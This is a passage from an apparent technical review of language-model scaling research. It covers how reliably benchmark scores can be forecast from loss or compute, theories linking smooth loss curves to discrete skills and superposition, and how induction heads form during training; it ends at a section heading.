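Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took published results on 46 tasks and checked how many had scores that closely fit a linear function of a transformed loss. They found that 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to reveal a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

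The choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, could reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues tested models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. When they plotted the CoQA scores against loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss. The C4 models seemed to have the advantage when the same scores were plotted against loss on computer code.

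Small differences in the experiments also changed the results. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, one of them with fewer answer choices per question. Scores followed a clean curve in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other group tested a wider range and found one.

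The 39% figure is the share of abilities that fitted one type of curve in one collection of experiments, not the share that are predictable in principle. Some of the failures come from noise or a narrow range of models, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. But their results make it risky to assume that a curve from one study will hold in another, even for the same test.

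### A power law for accuracy

Researchers at Apple got much more regular results by controlling the conditions closely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They kept the training data and recipe the same, and for their main experiments used 20 tokens per parameter. On twelve popular benchmarks, accuracy Q followed

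−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one.

This formula can produce a curve that looks like sudden emergence. Suppose that a model family reaches 20% accuracy at 10²¹ operations and that α is 0.2:

| Training compute | −ln Q | Accuracy |
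|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 6.41 | 0.2% |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.04 | 2% |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 8% |
| 10²¹ | 1.61 | 20% |
| 10²² | 1.02 | 36% |
| 10²³ | 0.64 | 53% |

Every tenfold increase in compute reduces −ln Q by the same proportion, although accuracy itself stays close to zero and then climbs. For answers scored by exact match, the law has the form that the p^L model predicts. In that model, −ln(accuracy) = L × ℓ, so if the loss on each token follows a power law, the negative log of accuracy does too. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to data and do not explain why it works. The p^L model cannot explain it for multiple-choice questions.

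They tested the law by fitting it to runs with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicting the results of larger runs, with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. On LBPP, a difficult programming test, the error was 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the score because the models solved few of the problems.

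These forecasts predict accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. The more usual method first predicts loss from compute, then predicts accuracy from that loss. In one comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage method did worse because errors in predicting loss grew when that loss was used to predict accuracy, even though loss on the correct answers tracked accuracy closely.

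Krajewski and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with A / N^α + B / D^β, the Chinchilla formula without its constant for irreducible loss, to cover other ratios of tokens to parameters. They left the constant out because a perfect model should be able to reach 100% accuracy, although wrongly labelled questions can make that impossible. The average error was 1.8 points on runs held back for testing, which included the largest budgets and a ratio of 160 tokens per parameter.

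The design of Krajewski and colleagues' study helps reconcile their success with the 39% found by Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks, trained all their models in the same way, and left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance because those results were too noisy to help the fit. Excluding these runs is sensible when fitting a curve, but it means their law cannot forecast when a model will first rise above chance. When they trained models only on C4, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance across the range of compute, so they had nothing to fit.

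### Learning from models that cannot yet do the task

Even when a model fails to solve a problem, the probability it assigns to a correct solution can vary. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used this probability to get information from models whose scores are uninformative. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model fell gradually during training, while larger models trained on the same text steadily improved. The small model's accuracy would have suggested that more training was harmful.

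rBridge takes a worked solution written by a frontier model and measures the small model's loss on each token. It gives more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about, so that steps in the reasoning count for more than formatting and word choice. Worked solutions also resemble ordinary text more closely than a benchmark's bare answers do, which matters because small models give noisy results on unfamiliar formats.

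Koh and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters at matching points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They used some of these points to fit the relationship between the small model's rBridge score and the large models' results on six reasoning benchmarks, then predicted the results at points they had held back from the same training runs. The average errors were about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Because the fit required results from the large models, the study did not show that a small model alone can forecast the abilities of one 32 times its size.

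In a tougher test, Koh and colleagues reused a fitted relationship on new data. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a different dataset and used it to predict how a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset would perform. They report a low error, but the high cost of training limited the test to one new dataset. The method still requires training a large model once before it can save the cost of training others.

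*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond loss. As a model processes a worked solution, the researchers record statistics such as how often the next token is among the model's five most likely guesses, or how uncertain the model is. Different ways of weighting the tokens give 80 proxy metrics, and they choose the one that extrapolates best during the early part of training.

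They applied this to a single run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Using only the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The proxy's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss on web text and 5.5 for one from compute. The proxy was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, but its worst error was 6.9 points, while both of the other methods were sometimes off by 10 points or more.

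The result is limited to one model, and the forecasts are for later in the same run, not for a larger model. The ten benchmarks are also fairly easy. On six harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues forecast the proxy metric over a fourfold increase in training but did not use it to forecast accuracy.

Proxy metrics can also help a developer choose between training datasets, which only requires predicting which of two models will do better. Two teams used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to rank 25 datasets by how well models with about a billion parameters would perform when trained on them. Guessing would put half the pairs of datasets in the right order. Koh and colleagues got 81% right and needed at least 100 times less compute than the best alternative they tested. Patel and colleagues got over 85% right with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a full-size run.

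General loss is least useful for comparing models trained in different ways. Patel and colleagues tried to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on difficult tests. The rank correlation with the actual results was 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.81 for a combination of proxy metrics, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They had to fit the combination to results on other tests, so it too required some knowledge of how the models performed.

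### What forecasters need to know first

The error figures look similar, but the studies extrapolate in different directions:

| Study | Starting point | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations | Larger models, up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of a run | The same model after 18 times as many steps | 2.4 points |
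| Koh and colleagues | A 1-billion-parameter model | Models 13 and 32 times larger, after fitting to their results | 1.3 to 1.5 points |

Longer forecasts are possible in favourable cases. OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted the average of the log pass rates, which is smoother than the results on individual problems. Results on some problems got worse with scale even when the average improved steadily.

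All of these forecasts are for tests that already exist. A forecaster needs questions with known answers, and either smaller models that score above chance or worked solutions on which to measure the smaller models. The training data and recipe also have to stay much the same, since a change in either can alter the curve. None of the methods can identify abilities that a future model will have but nobody has thought to test.

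Forecasting an ability from loss also requires a reliable forecast of the loss itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first fifth of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best language models cut the error by about two-thirds compared with assuming the loss would stay at its last value. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best reduction was 43%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

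Sudden gains like the one on Word in Context remain difficult to forecast. PaLM succeeded at the task with about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3 model, a smaller increase than some of these forecasts cover. But GPT-3 scored at chance when given one example, and a method like Krajewski and colleagues' would have discarded that score. Measuring how well the GPT-3 models predicted correct explanations of word meanings might have revealed progress that wasn't visible in the scores, though nobody has shown that it would have.

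## What theories connect a smooth loss curve to separate internal skills?

Average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns every skill abruptly, because the average covers many skills that arrive at different times. Researchers have built small networks that learn this way. But other theories derive the same kind of curve from quite different internal changes, and transformers produce it even on data with no obvious skills to learn.

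### A power law from unlearned skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the units of learning "quanta". A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list, which a model either has or lacks. Michaud and colleagues assume that models learn quanta in order of usefulness and that the frequency with which text calls for each one follows a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, starting from 1 for the most useful, the share of predictions that depend on it is

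p_k = k^−(α + 1) / ζ

where ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 100%.

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on a single quantum. The loss on that prediction is b if the model has not learned the quantum and a if it has. A model that has learned the n most useful quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need something the model has not learned. For large n, an integral approximates it well, which gives

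L ≈ a + (b − a) / (α × ζ) × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the last term has the same form as Chinchilla's model penalty, A / N^α.

For a numerical case, take α = 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla exponent, and suppose that lacking a skill costs 2 nats on each prediction that needs it:

| Skills learned | Predictions needing an unlearned skill | Excess loss | How often text needs the next skill |
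|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 0.73 | Once in 88 predictions |
| 100 | 16% | 0.33 | Once in 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.15 | Once in 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 0.07 | Once in 870,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills divides the excess loss by about 2.2. When the model learns its 10,001st skill, the loss on the predictions that need it drops by 2 nats, but the average loss drops by only about two millionths of a nat, which is too small to see on a loss curve.

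The theory also links the exponents for parameters and data. Suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum. With D training examples, the quantum of rank k appears about D × p_k times, so the number of quanta with enough examples grows as D^(1 / (α + 1)). The excess loss then falls as D^(−α / (α + 1)). With the Chinchilla study's published value of α = 0.34, the predicted data exponent is 0.25, near the published 0.28. The agreement is worse with the corrected fit, where α = 0.348 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.26 but the fitted one is 0.366.

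*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training steps, where the quantization model usually predicts improvement that is too slow. Its proposed "Domino" model keeps the discrete skills but makes the exponents for parameters and training steps equal, which seems closer to published results. Both models predict an exponent of zero if the frequencies at which skills are used fall as 1/k, which clearly disagrees with observation.

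Discrete skills can also produce power laws even if the skills' frequencies don't follow one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) models training as getting past barriers whose heights follow an exponential distribution. If the time to pass a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law.

### Parity puzzles and real text

To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built a task that satisfies its assumptions. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker that selects one of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle has its own set of three bits, and the network must tell whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Some puzzles appear far more often than others, with the frequency of the kth most common puzzle proportional to k^−1.4.

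Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on a mix of common and rare puzzles. The average loss followed approximate power laws in parameters, data and training steps. But the loss on each puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped, generally earlier for common puzzles than for rare ones. The experiment shows that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth scaling law. It isn't evidence that language works this way, because the researchers built both the separate skills and the power law into the data.

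In the parity task, each puzzle is either solved or unsolved, so losses cluster around two values. Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Pythia models, a public family trained on the Pile, using about 10 million tokens of test text. Losses on real tokens showed no such split. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that these predictions depend on many quanta, as height depends on many genes.

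That explanation makes the theory hard to refute. A sudden drop counts as one quantum and a gradual improvement as several, so the theory fits a curve of either shape. The sudden drops could also be noise, because each model size was trained only once. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that it may be simpler to treat scaling as smooth at every level.

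They also tried to find quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the parameters to improve that prediction. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, including one in which the model continued sequences of numbers.

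If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank at a rate set by the scaling exponent α. The expected slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because slopes within 0.2 of the measured one correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes most published exponents for language. The expected slope is also doubtful because it came from a fit without a constant for irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including the constant nearly doubles the exponent, which would move the expected slope to about −1.16. That is closer to the measured slope, but the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish −1.16 from −1.08.

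Even if the theory is right, the loss curve shows only how many skills there are at each level of usefulness. The curve would be the same if French spelling ranked 500th and long division 50,000th, or the reverse. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This would require studying both the text and the ability, and it might still fail if some skills depend on others, a possibility their model leaves out.

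### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the scaling law and ask what a lower loss implies about skills. They first explain why behaviour might change much when a tenfold increase in training text changes the total loss only slightly. Most of the loss is irreducible, they say, and the rest falls by about half when parameters and tokens both increase tenfold.

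They argue that this excess contains the model's misunderstandings. In a classic example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a 50% chance, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is excess.

The theory represents language as a network of links between skills and short texts. Its main assumptions are:

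- Each text requires k skills, which nature draws independently at random from a large set.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text.
- The average loss on those questions closely tracks the excess loss in next-token prediction, to within a factor of about 1.1.

Suppose the average loss on the questions is 0.05. Arora and Goyal count a text as misunderstood if the loss on its questions is at least 0.5, so the model misunderstands at most 10% of texts. Its failure rate on a particular skill could still be much higher. For example, the errors could be concentrated in texts that involve irony, leaving the model unable to handle irony at all.

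The random mixing of skills carries the argument past this obstacle. A text that needs irony also needs several other skills that have nothing to do with it. For a large group of skills to be weak at once, the errors would have to fall on texts where many members of the group happen to meet, and there are too few of those. Let θ be the share of misunderstood texts, and take any group that makes up a share s of all skills. On average the group would account for a share s of the skills in those texts. It cannot account for a larger share q if

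H(θ) < k × θ × [q × ln(q / s) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − s))]

where H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ). The left side reflects how many sets of texts the errors could occupy, and the right side how unlikely such a concentration is in any one of them.

If a model misunderstands 10% of texts and each text uses eight skills, any fifth of the skills can make up at most about 61% of the skills in the misunderstood texts. So at least 80% of skills have errors in at most about 31% of the texts that use them. With 16 skills per text, the 31% falls to about 24%. Arora and Goyal take this as a reason to expect models to learn skills more effectively from complex text, provided that the loss falls equally fast on it.

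The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. Suppose texts are joined into pairs, and a pair counts as misunderstood if the model fails on either half. Pairing at most doubles the error rate, and halving the model's excess loss offsets that increase. Each pair of texts contains twice as many skills as a single text, and these can be regrouped as k random pairs of skills. A model with half the excess loss therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the original model had for single skills. By this argument, increasing parameters and tokens tenfold each, which takes a hundred times the compute, extends competence from single skills to pairs. A second such increase extends it to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

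Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, so the model could have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training. If the assumptions hold, it must be combining skills in new ways.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that text mixes skills at random, which does not follow from a scaling law. Real texts on organic chemistry, for example, need many of the same skills, and errors could be concentrated in them. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but say their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each one. The guarantee also does not cover any particular skill, because the one a forecaster cares about could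 be in the remaining 20%.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* also leaves out mechanisms on purpose. It defines a skill by the texts that require it, so a model could be competent at a pair of skills whether it uses two circuits together, one circuit for both, or some other method. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a similar network of texts and skills but adds layers of advanced skills that have simpler ones as prerequisites. This makes the order of learning more realistic, but the paper doesn't identify a mechanism either.

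### Packing features into too few dimensions

In the quantization model, a small network lacks the rarer skills altogether. But a network can also store more features than it can keep separate. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is French". The network's internal state is a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space, and the network represents each feature as a direction in that space.

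A state of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but each direction then overlaps each of the others with a magnitude of 0.5, so reading one feature picks up interference from the other two. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition, and it works much better in high dimensions. With m dimensions and far more than m features, the overlaps can be as small as about 1/√m. A state with 1,000 dimensions could in theory hold 50,000 features with typical overlaps of around 0.03.

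In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive a scaling law from this geometry. They trained a small network to compress a long list of features, some more frequent than others, into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. They controlled how much superposition the network used by changing the weight decay, which they could also reverse to make parameters grow.

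With weak superposition, the network stored the most frequent features cleanly and left out the rest. Its loss came from the total frequency of the features it left out, which is the same sum as in the quantization model. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. If the frequency of the k-th most common feature was proportional to 1/k^s, with s above 1, the loss fell as about 1/m^(s − 1).

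With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. The overlap between features scales as 1/√m, where m is the network's width, and the error scales as the square of the overlap, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held whether feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The loss fell faster than 1/m only when a few features were far more common than the others.

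Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of public language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the tokens' directions in the model's last layer. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, and for the Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88. Parameters in those models grow as about m^2.5, so if this part of the loss fell exactly as 1/m, its exponent for parameters would be 0.40. The fitted exponent is 0.35.

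This agreement is impressive for such a simple theory. Token frequencies are also evidence for strong superposition. They fall roughly as 1/k, where k is a token's frequency rank, and the weak version predicts that loss would then improve almost not at all with width. But the theory covers only how a model represents tokens, and most of a transformer's computation happens in the layers between input and output. Liu, Liu and Gore account for these layers by assuming that, in well-proportioned models, limited depth adds about as much loss as limited width. They did not derive how loss changes with the amount of training data.

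The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the measurements support an interpretation of the last layer but do not identify what drives the loss in the whole network. It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary width or feature statistics.

### Scaling laws on random graphs

Many explanations trace the power law in loss to a power law in the data, such as one in the frequencies of words or skills. In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a transformer's loss can follow a power law even when the data has none. They generated a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and trained two-layer transformers on walks through it. Each point is a token, and the next token is a neighbour chosen at random. All points have roughly the same number of neighbours, so neither the token frequencies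 nor the step probabilities follow a power law.

The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted these curves better than exponentials, with average squared errors about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

The model only has to learn a table listing each point's neighbours. Each row could be called a quantum, but the rows are about equally useful. If the network learned them one at a time, the loss would fall linearly with the number of rows learned, and the quantization model would give no power law. The superposition theory fits this case better because it does not need power-law frequencies, though Barkeshli and colleagues did not test it. They suggest that power laws might develop in the model's internal activity even when the data have none.

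The result removes one reason to believe in quanta in language, since a power law in the loss is not by itself evidence of a power law in skills. It does not rule quanta out, and language does have power-law frequencies. The exponents from the random graphs depended on a careful search for good training settings and on the range of model sizes included in the fit.

In other experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues kept the two-layer design and made the text gradually more realistic:

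| Training text | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages written mostly by people | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents contain some information about the text. But the exponent for parameters was the same for human writing as for a two-layer transformer's output, which must lack much of the structure of real language.

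A more conventional training set-up gave an average exponent of 0.35 for parameters on web text, almost exactly the corrected Chinchilla value. The models trained this way had two layers, compared with Chinchilla's 80, and could use at most 100 tokens of context. Only Chinchilla is deep enough for circuits with many steps, so the exponent alone is not enough to tell whether a model could contain them.

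### Exponents from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (February 2026) predicted the exponent for data from two measurements of real text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as context grows. With n tokens of context, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its minimum shrinks as n^−γ. The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, a decay they describe as n^−c.

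A model has to detect these connections from a limited sample. Random noise in the measured connections shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens. The model can therefore use tokens up to a distance n at which the connection is about as strong as the noise:

n^−c ≈ D^(−1/2), so n ≈ D^(1 / (2c))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the remaining excess loss comes from the context it cannot yet use:

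excess loss ∝ n^−γ ∝ D^(−γ / (2c))

| Text | γ | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text lets the model use context 3.7 times as long and divides the excess loss by 1.5. Transformers trained from scratch on both datasets had learning curves consistent with the predicted exponents. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled those curves as the theory prescribes and found that the curves fell approximately onto a single curve. This is stronger evidence than a matching exponent because it tests the proposed mechanism as well as its effect on the average loss.

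The tests were small, however, with usable context reaching only a few tens of tokens, compared with 100,000 or more in current models. The researchers also needed trained language models to estimate γ, although models of different designs gave similar values. The theory covers only models large enough that data is the limiting factor, so it does not explain Chinchilla's exponent for parameters.

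When a model becomes able to use a longer context, something inside it must have changed. But the theory does not predict which circuits carry information across that distance, or whether they form gradually or suddenly.

### One curve, several mechanisms

Each theory implies a different change inside a model, which researchers could test with something other than the loss curve:

| Theory | What improves | A possible test |
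|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | The model gains whole skills, the most useful first | Check whether small models completely lack the mechanisms for rarer skills |
| Liu, Liu and Gore | Features that are already present interfere less | Reduce the overlaps in a language model of fixed width and see whether the loss falls as predicted |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | The model uses more distant context | Measure the loss at each context length as training data increases |

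The network that Liu, Liu and Gore trained gives the simplest example of the problem. By their formulas, loss falls as 1/m, where m is the network's width, under weak superposition if the frequency of the kth most common feature falls as 1/k², and also under strong superposition if it falls as 1/k. The two loss curves have the same exponent, but a rare feature that is missing from a narrow network under weak superposition and appears only in a wider one would already be present under strong superposition, with noise that decreases as the network widens.

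Several mechanisms could also operate at once in a large model, each dominating in a different range of sizes or on a different kind of text, and a good power-law fit would not reveal this. A measured exponent can rule out a theory that predicts a different value, as the data exponent may do for the simplest quantization model, but a match does not prove the theory correct.

### Equal loss, different abilities

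These theories mostly concern how loss changes with scale. A more direct test is to hold the loss fixed and see whether something else can vary. Liu and colleagues did this in 2022 with text generated from a random grammar. They trained two transformers with 235 million parameters each, one normally and one with an extra objective designed to harm its performance on other tasks without raising its pretraining loss. They also considered a hypothetical "lookup table", a model whose internal representation of a text is the list of correct probabilities for its missing words.

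The tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories in the text, using linear probes:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst results. Ordinary training produced representations more useful than the correct answers to the pretraining task. A scaling law would put all three models at nearly the same point on the curve.

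The two trained models did differ in sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. On a third task, Liu and colleagues estimated a sharpness of 8 for the normally trained model, which scored 55.7%, and 19 for the deliberately harmed one, which scored 50.2%. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training drifts towards flatter solutions after the loss has stopped falling.

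A similar gap can appear in ordinary pretraining, not only in extreme cases like a deliberately harmful objective or an imaginary lookup table. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 3 billion parameters on a realistic mixture of text. Their method, also called Nexus, favours updates that help with several sources of text at once. It barely changed the pretraining loss, from 1.606 with the standard optimiser to 1.602, but accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems rose from 44% to 59%, and the average over eight tests rose from 37.1% to 40.3%.

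Another optimiser, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029, about seven times as much, but raised the average score by only 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues also tried four strengths of their method. From the weakest to the third weakest, the loss rose slightly, from 1.598 to 1.602, while the average score rose from 38.2% to 40.2%. At the strongest, the loss rose to 1.622 and the average score fell to 37.7%.

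The gains were uneven. The score on one science test fell by 3.2 points, and at 1 billion parameters GSM8K improved by only 2 points. The loss on a separate collection of text, which the researchers had found to track test results closely, fell by 0.012. So the two models differed in what they could predict, but their loss on the pretraining text barely differed.

These results are consistent with Arora and Goyal's assumption that understanding tracks excess loss, because the assumption concerns an average over all text and a few tests can differ from that average. But they show why the assumption can't be used to predict a particular skill. Changing the optimiser moved the GSM8K score by 15 points, even though both models had the same N and D, the only variables in the scaling formulas.

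## What changes inside models as they grow and train?

Researchers study internal changes that a loss curve doesn't show by examining models saved at different stages of training and comparing models of different sizes. On simple tasks, the main mechanisms form after similar amounts of text in small and large models, and larger models seem to use much the same procedures with more components. There is much less evidence that larger models develop new kinds of internal patterns.

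### How an induction head completes a sequence

The best-studied example is induction heads, which are attention heads that repeat whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked them during the training of 34 transformers.

One of their test passages is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times. The tokeniser splits it into four tokens. Suppose that a model has read the phrase once and has now reached "The Durs" again:

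| Position | Token | Mark left by a head in an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | (none) |
| 2 | D | comes after "The" |
| 3 | urs | comes after "D" |
| 4 | leys | comes after "urs" |
| 5 | had | comes after "leys" |
| … | … | … |
| 40 | The | comes after the token at position 39 |
| 41 | D | comes after "The" |
| 42 | urs | comes after "D" |

To predict the token at position 43, the induction head at position 42 attends to an earlier position marked "comes after urs", which is position 4. The token there is "leys", so the head raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

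Induction heads can continue a repeated sequence of any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify them by giving a model a random sequence twice, where memorised phrases don't help. Copying from earlier text can also make predictions worse. In one passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

### A mechanism that shows in the loss curve

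Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. They measure it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Early in training, this difference is less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it grows abruptly to about 0.4 nats, and it stays about the same for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

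Induction heads form in the same window. The loss curve also has a small bump there, where loss briefly falls faster than just before or after. One-layer models have no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

A single mechanism is rarely visible in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change it. The Chinchilla formula still does not include the bump, because it is a smooth function of the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of at least 5 billion tokens, so their models had probably passed this stage by the end of even the shortest runs.

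Two experiments support the idea that induction heads cause the improvement. In one, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could search for a blend of a token and the one before it, which removes the need for a second layer. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. In the other, they removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, and almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

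The evidence for large models is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each to compare. Induction heads and in-context learning might both depend on another change that happens at the same time, such as the model learning to pass information from one layer to another.

Loss fell by about 0.4 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens across model sizes. Larger models predicted text better overall, but nearly all of their advantage was already present at the 50th token. This doesn't prove that large and small models use context in the same way, because gaining another 0.4 nats from a lower starting loss may take extra mechanisms.

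Later changes are harder to link to the loss. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) measured how well recent parameter changes predicted the next ones in three Pythia models, from about 15 billion tokens onwards. The patterns differed between attention and MLP parameters, and no single event in the loss curve accounted for them.

### Predicting when induction heads form

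Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple formula for the timing. It uses the batch size b, which is the number of text sequences a model processes before each update of its parameters, and the length s of each sequence in tokens:

updates = 574,000 / (b^0.37 × s^0.62)

Each update processes b × s tokens, so the number of training tokens is

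tokens = 574,000 × b^0.63 × s^0.38

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Aoyama and colleagues had also tried including model size in the formula, but it made no significant difference. For some typical settings, the formula gives:

| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Updates before induction heads form | Training tokens |
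|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 (as in Pythia) | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

These figures mark the start of the rise, so they come before estimates of when the heads are fully formed. The first two rows could describe models with the same number of parameters, trained on the same text. The Chinchilla formula would give both the same loss, but one would need nine times as many tokens before its induction heads began to form. This is probably the best forecast of an internal pattern so far for language models, and it depends on two settings that the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

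The formation of induction heads also depends on the text. They never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short sequences contain too few repeated pairs of tokens. In experiments with artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. Induction heads did not form if either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency.

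Models whose heads formed earlier did not always reach a lower final loss. With training fixed at 1 billion tokens and sequences at 1,024 tokens, larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose with larger batches.

### The same algorithms at different sizes

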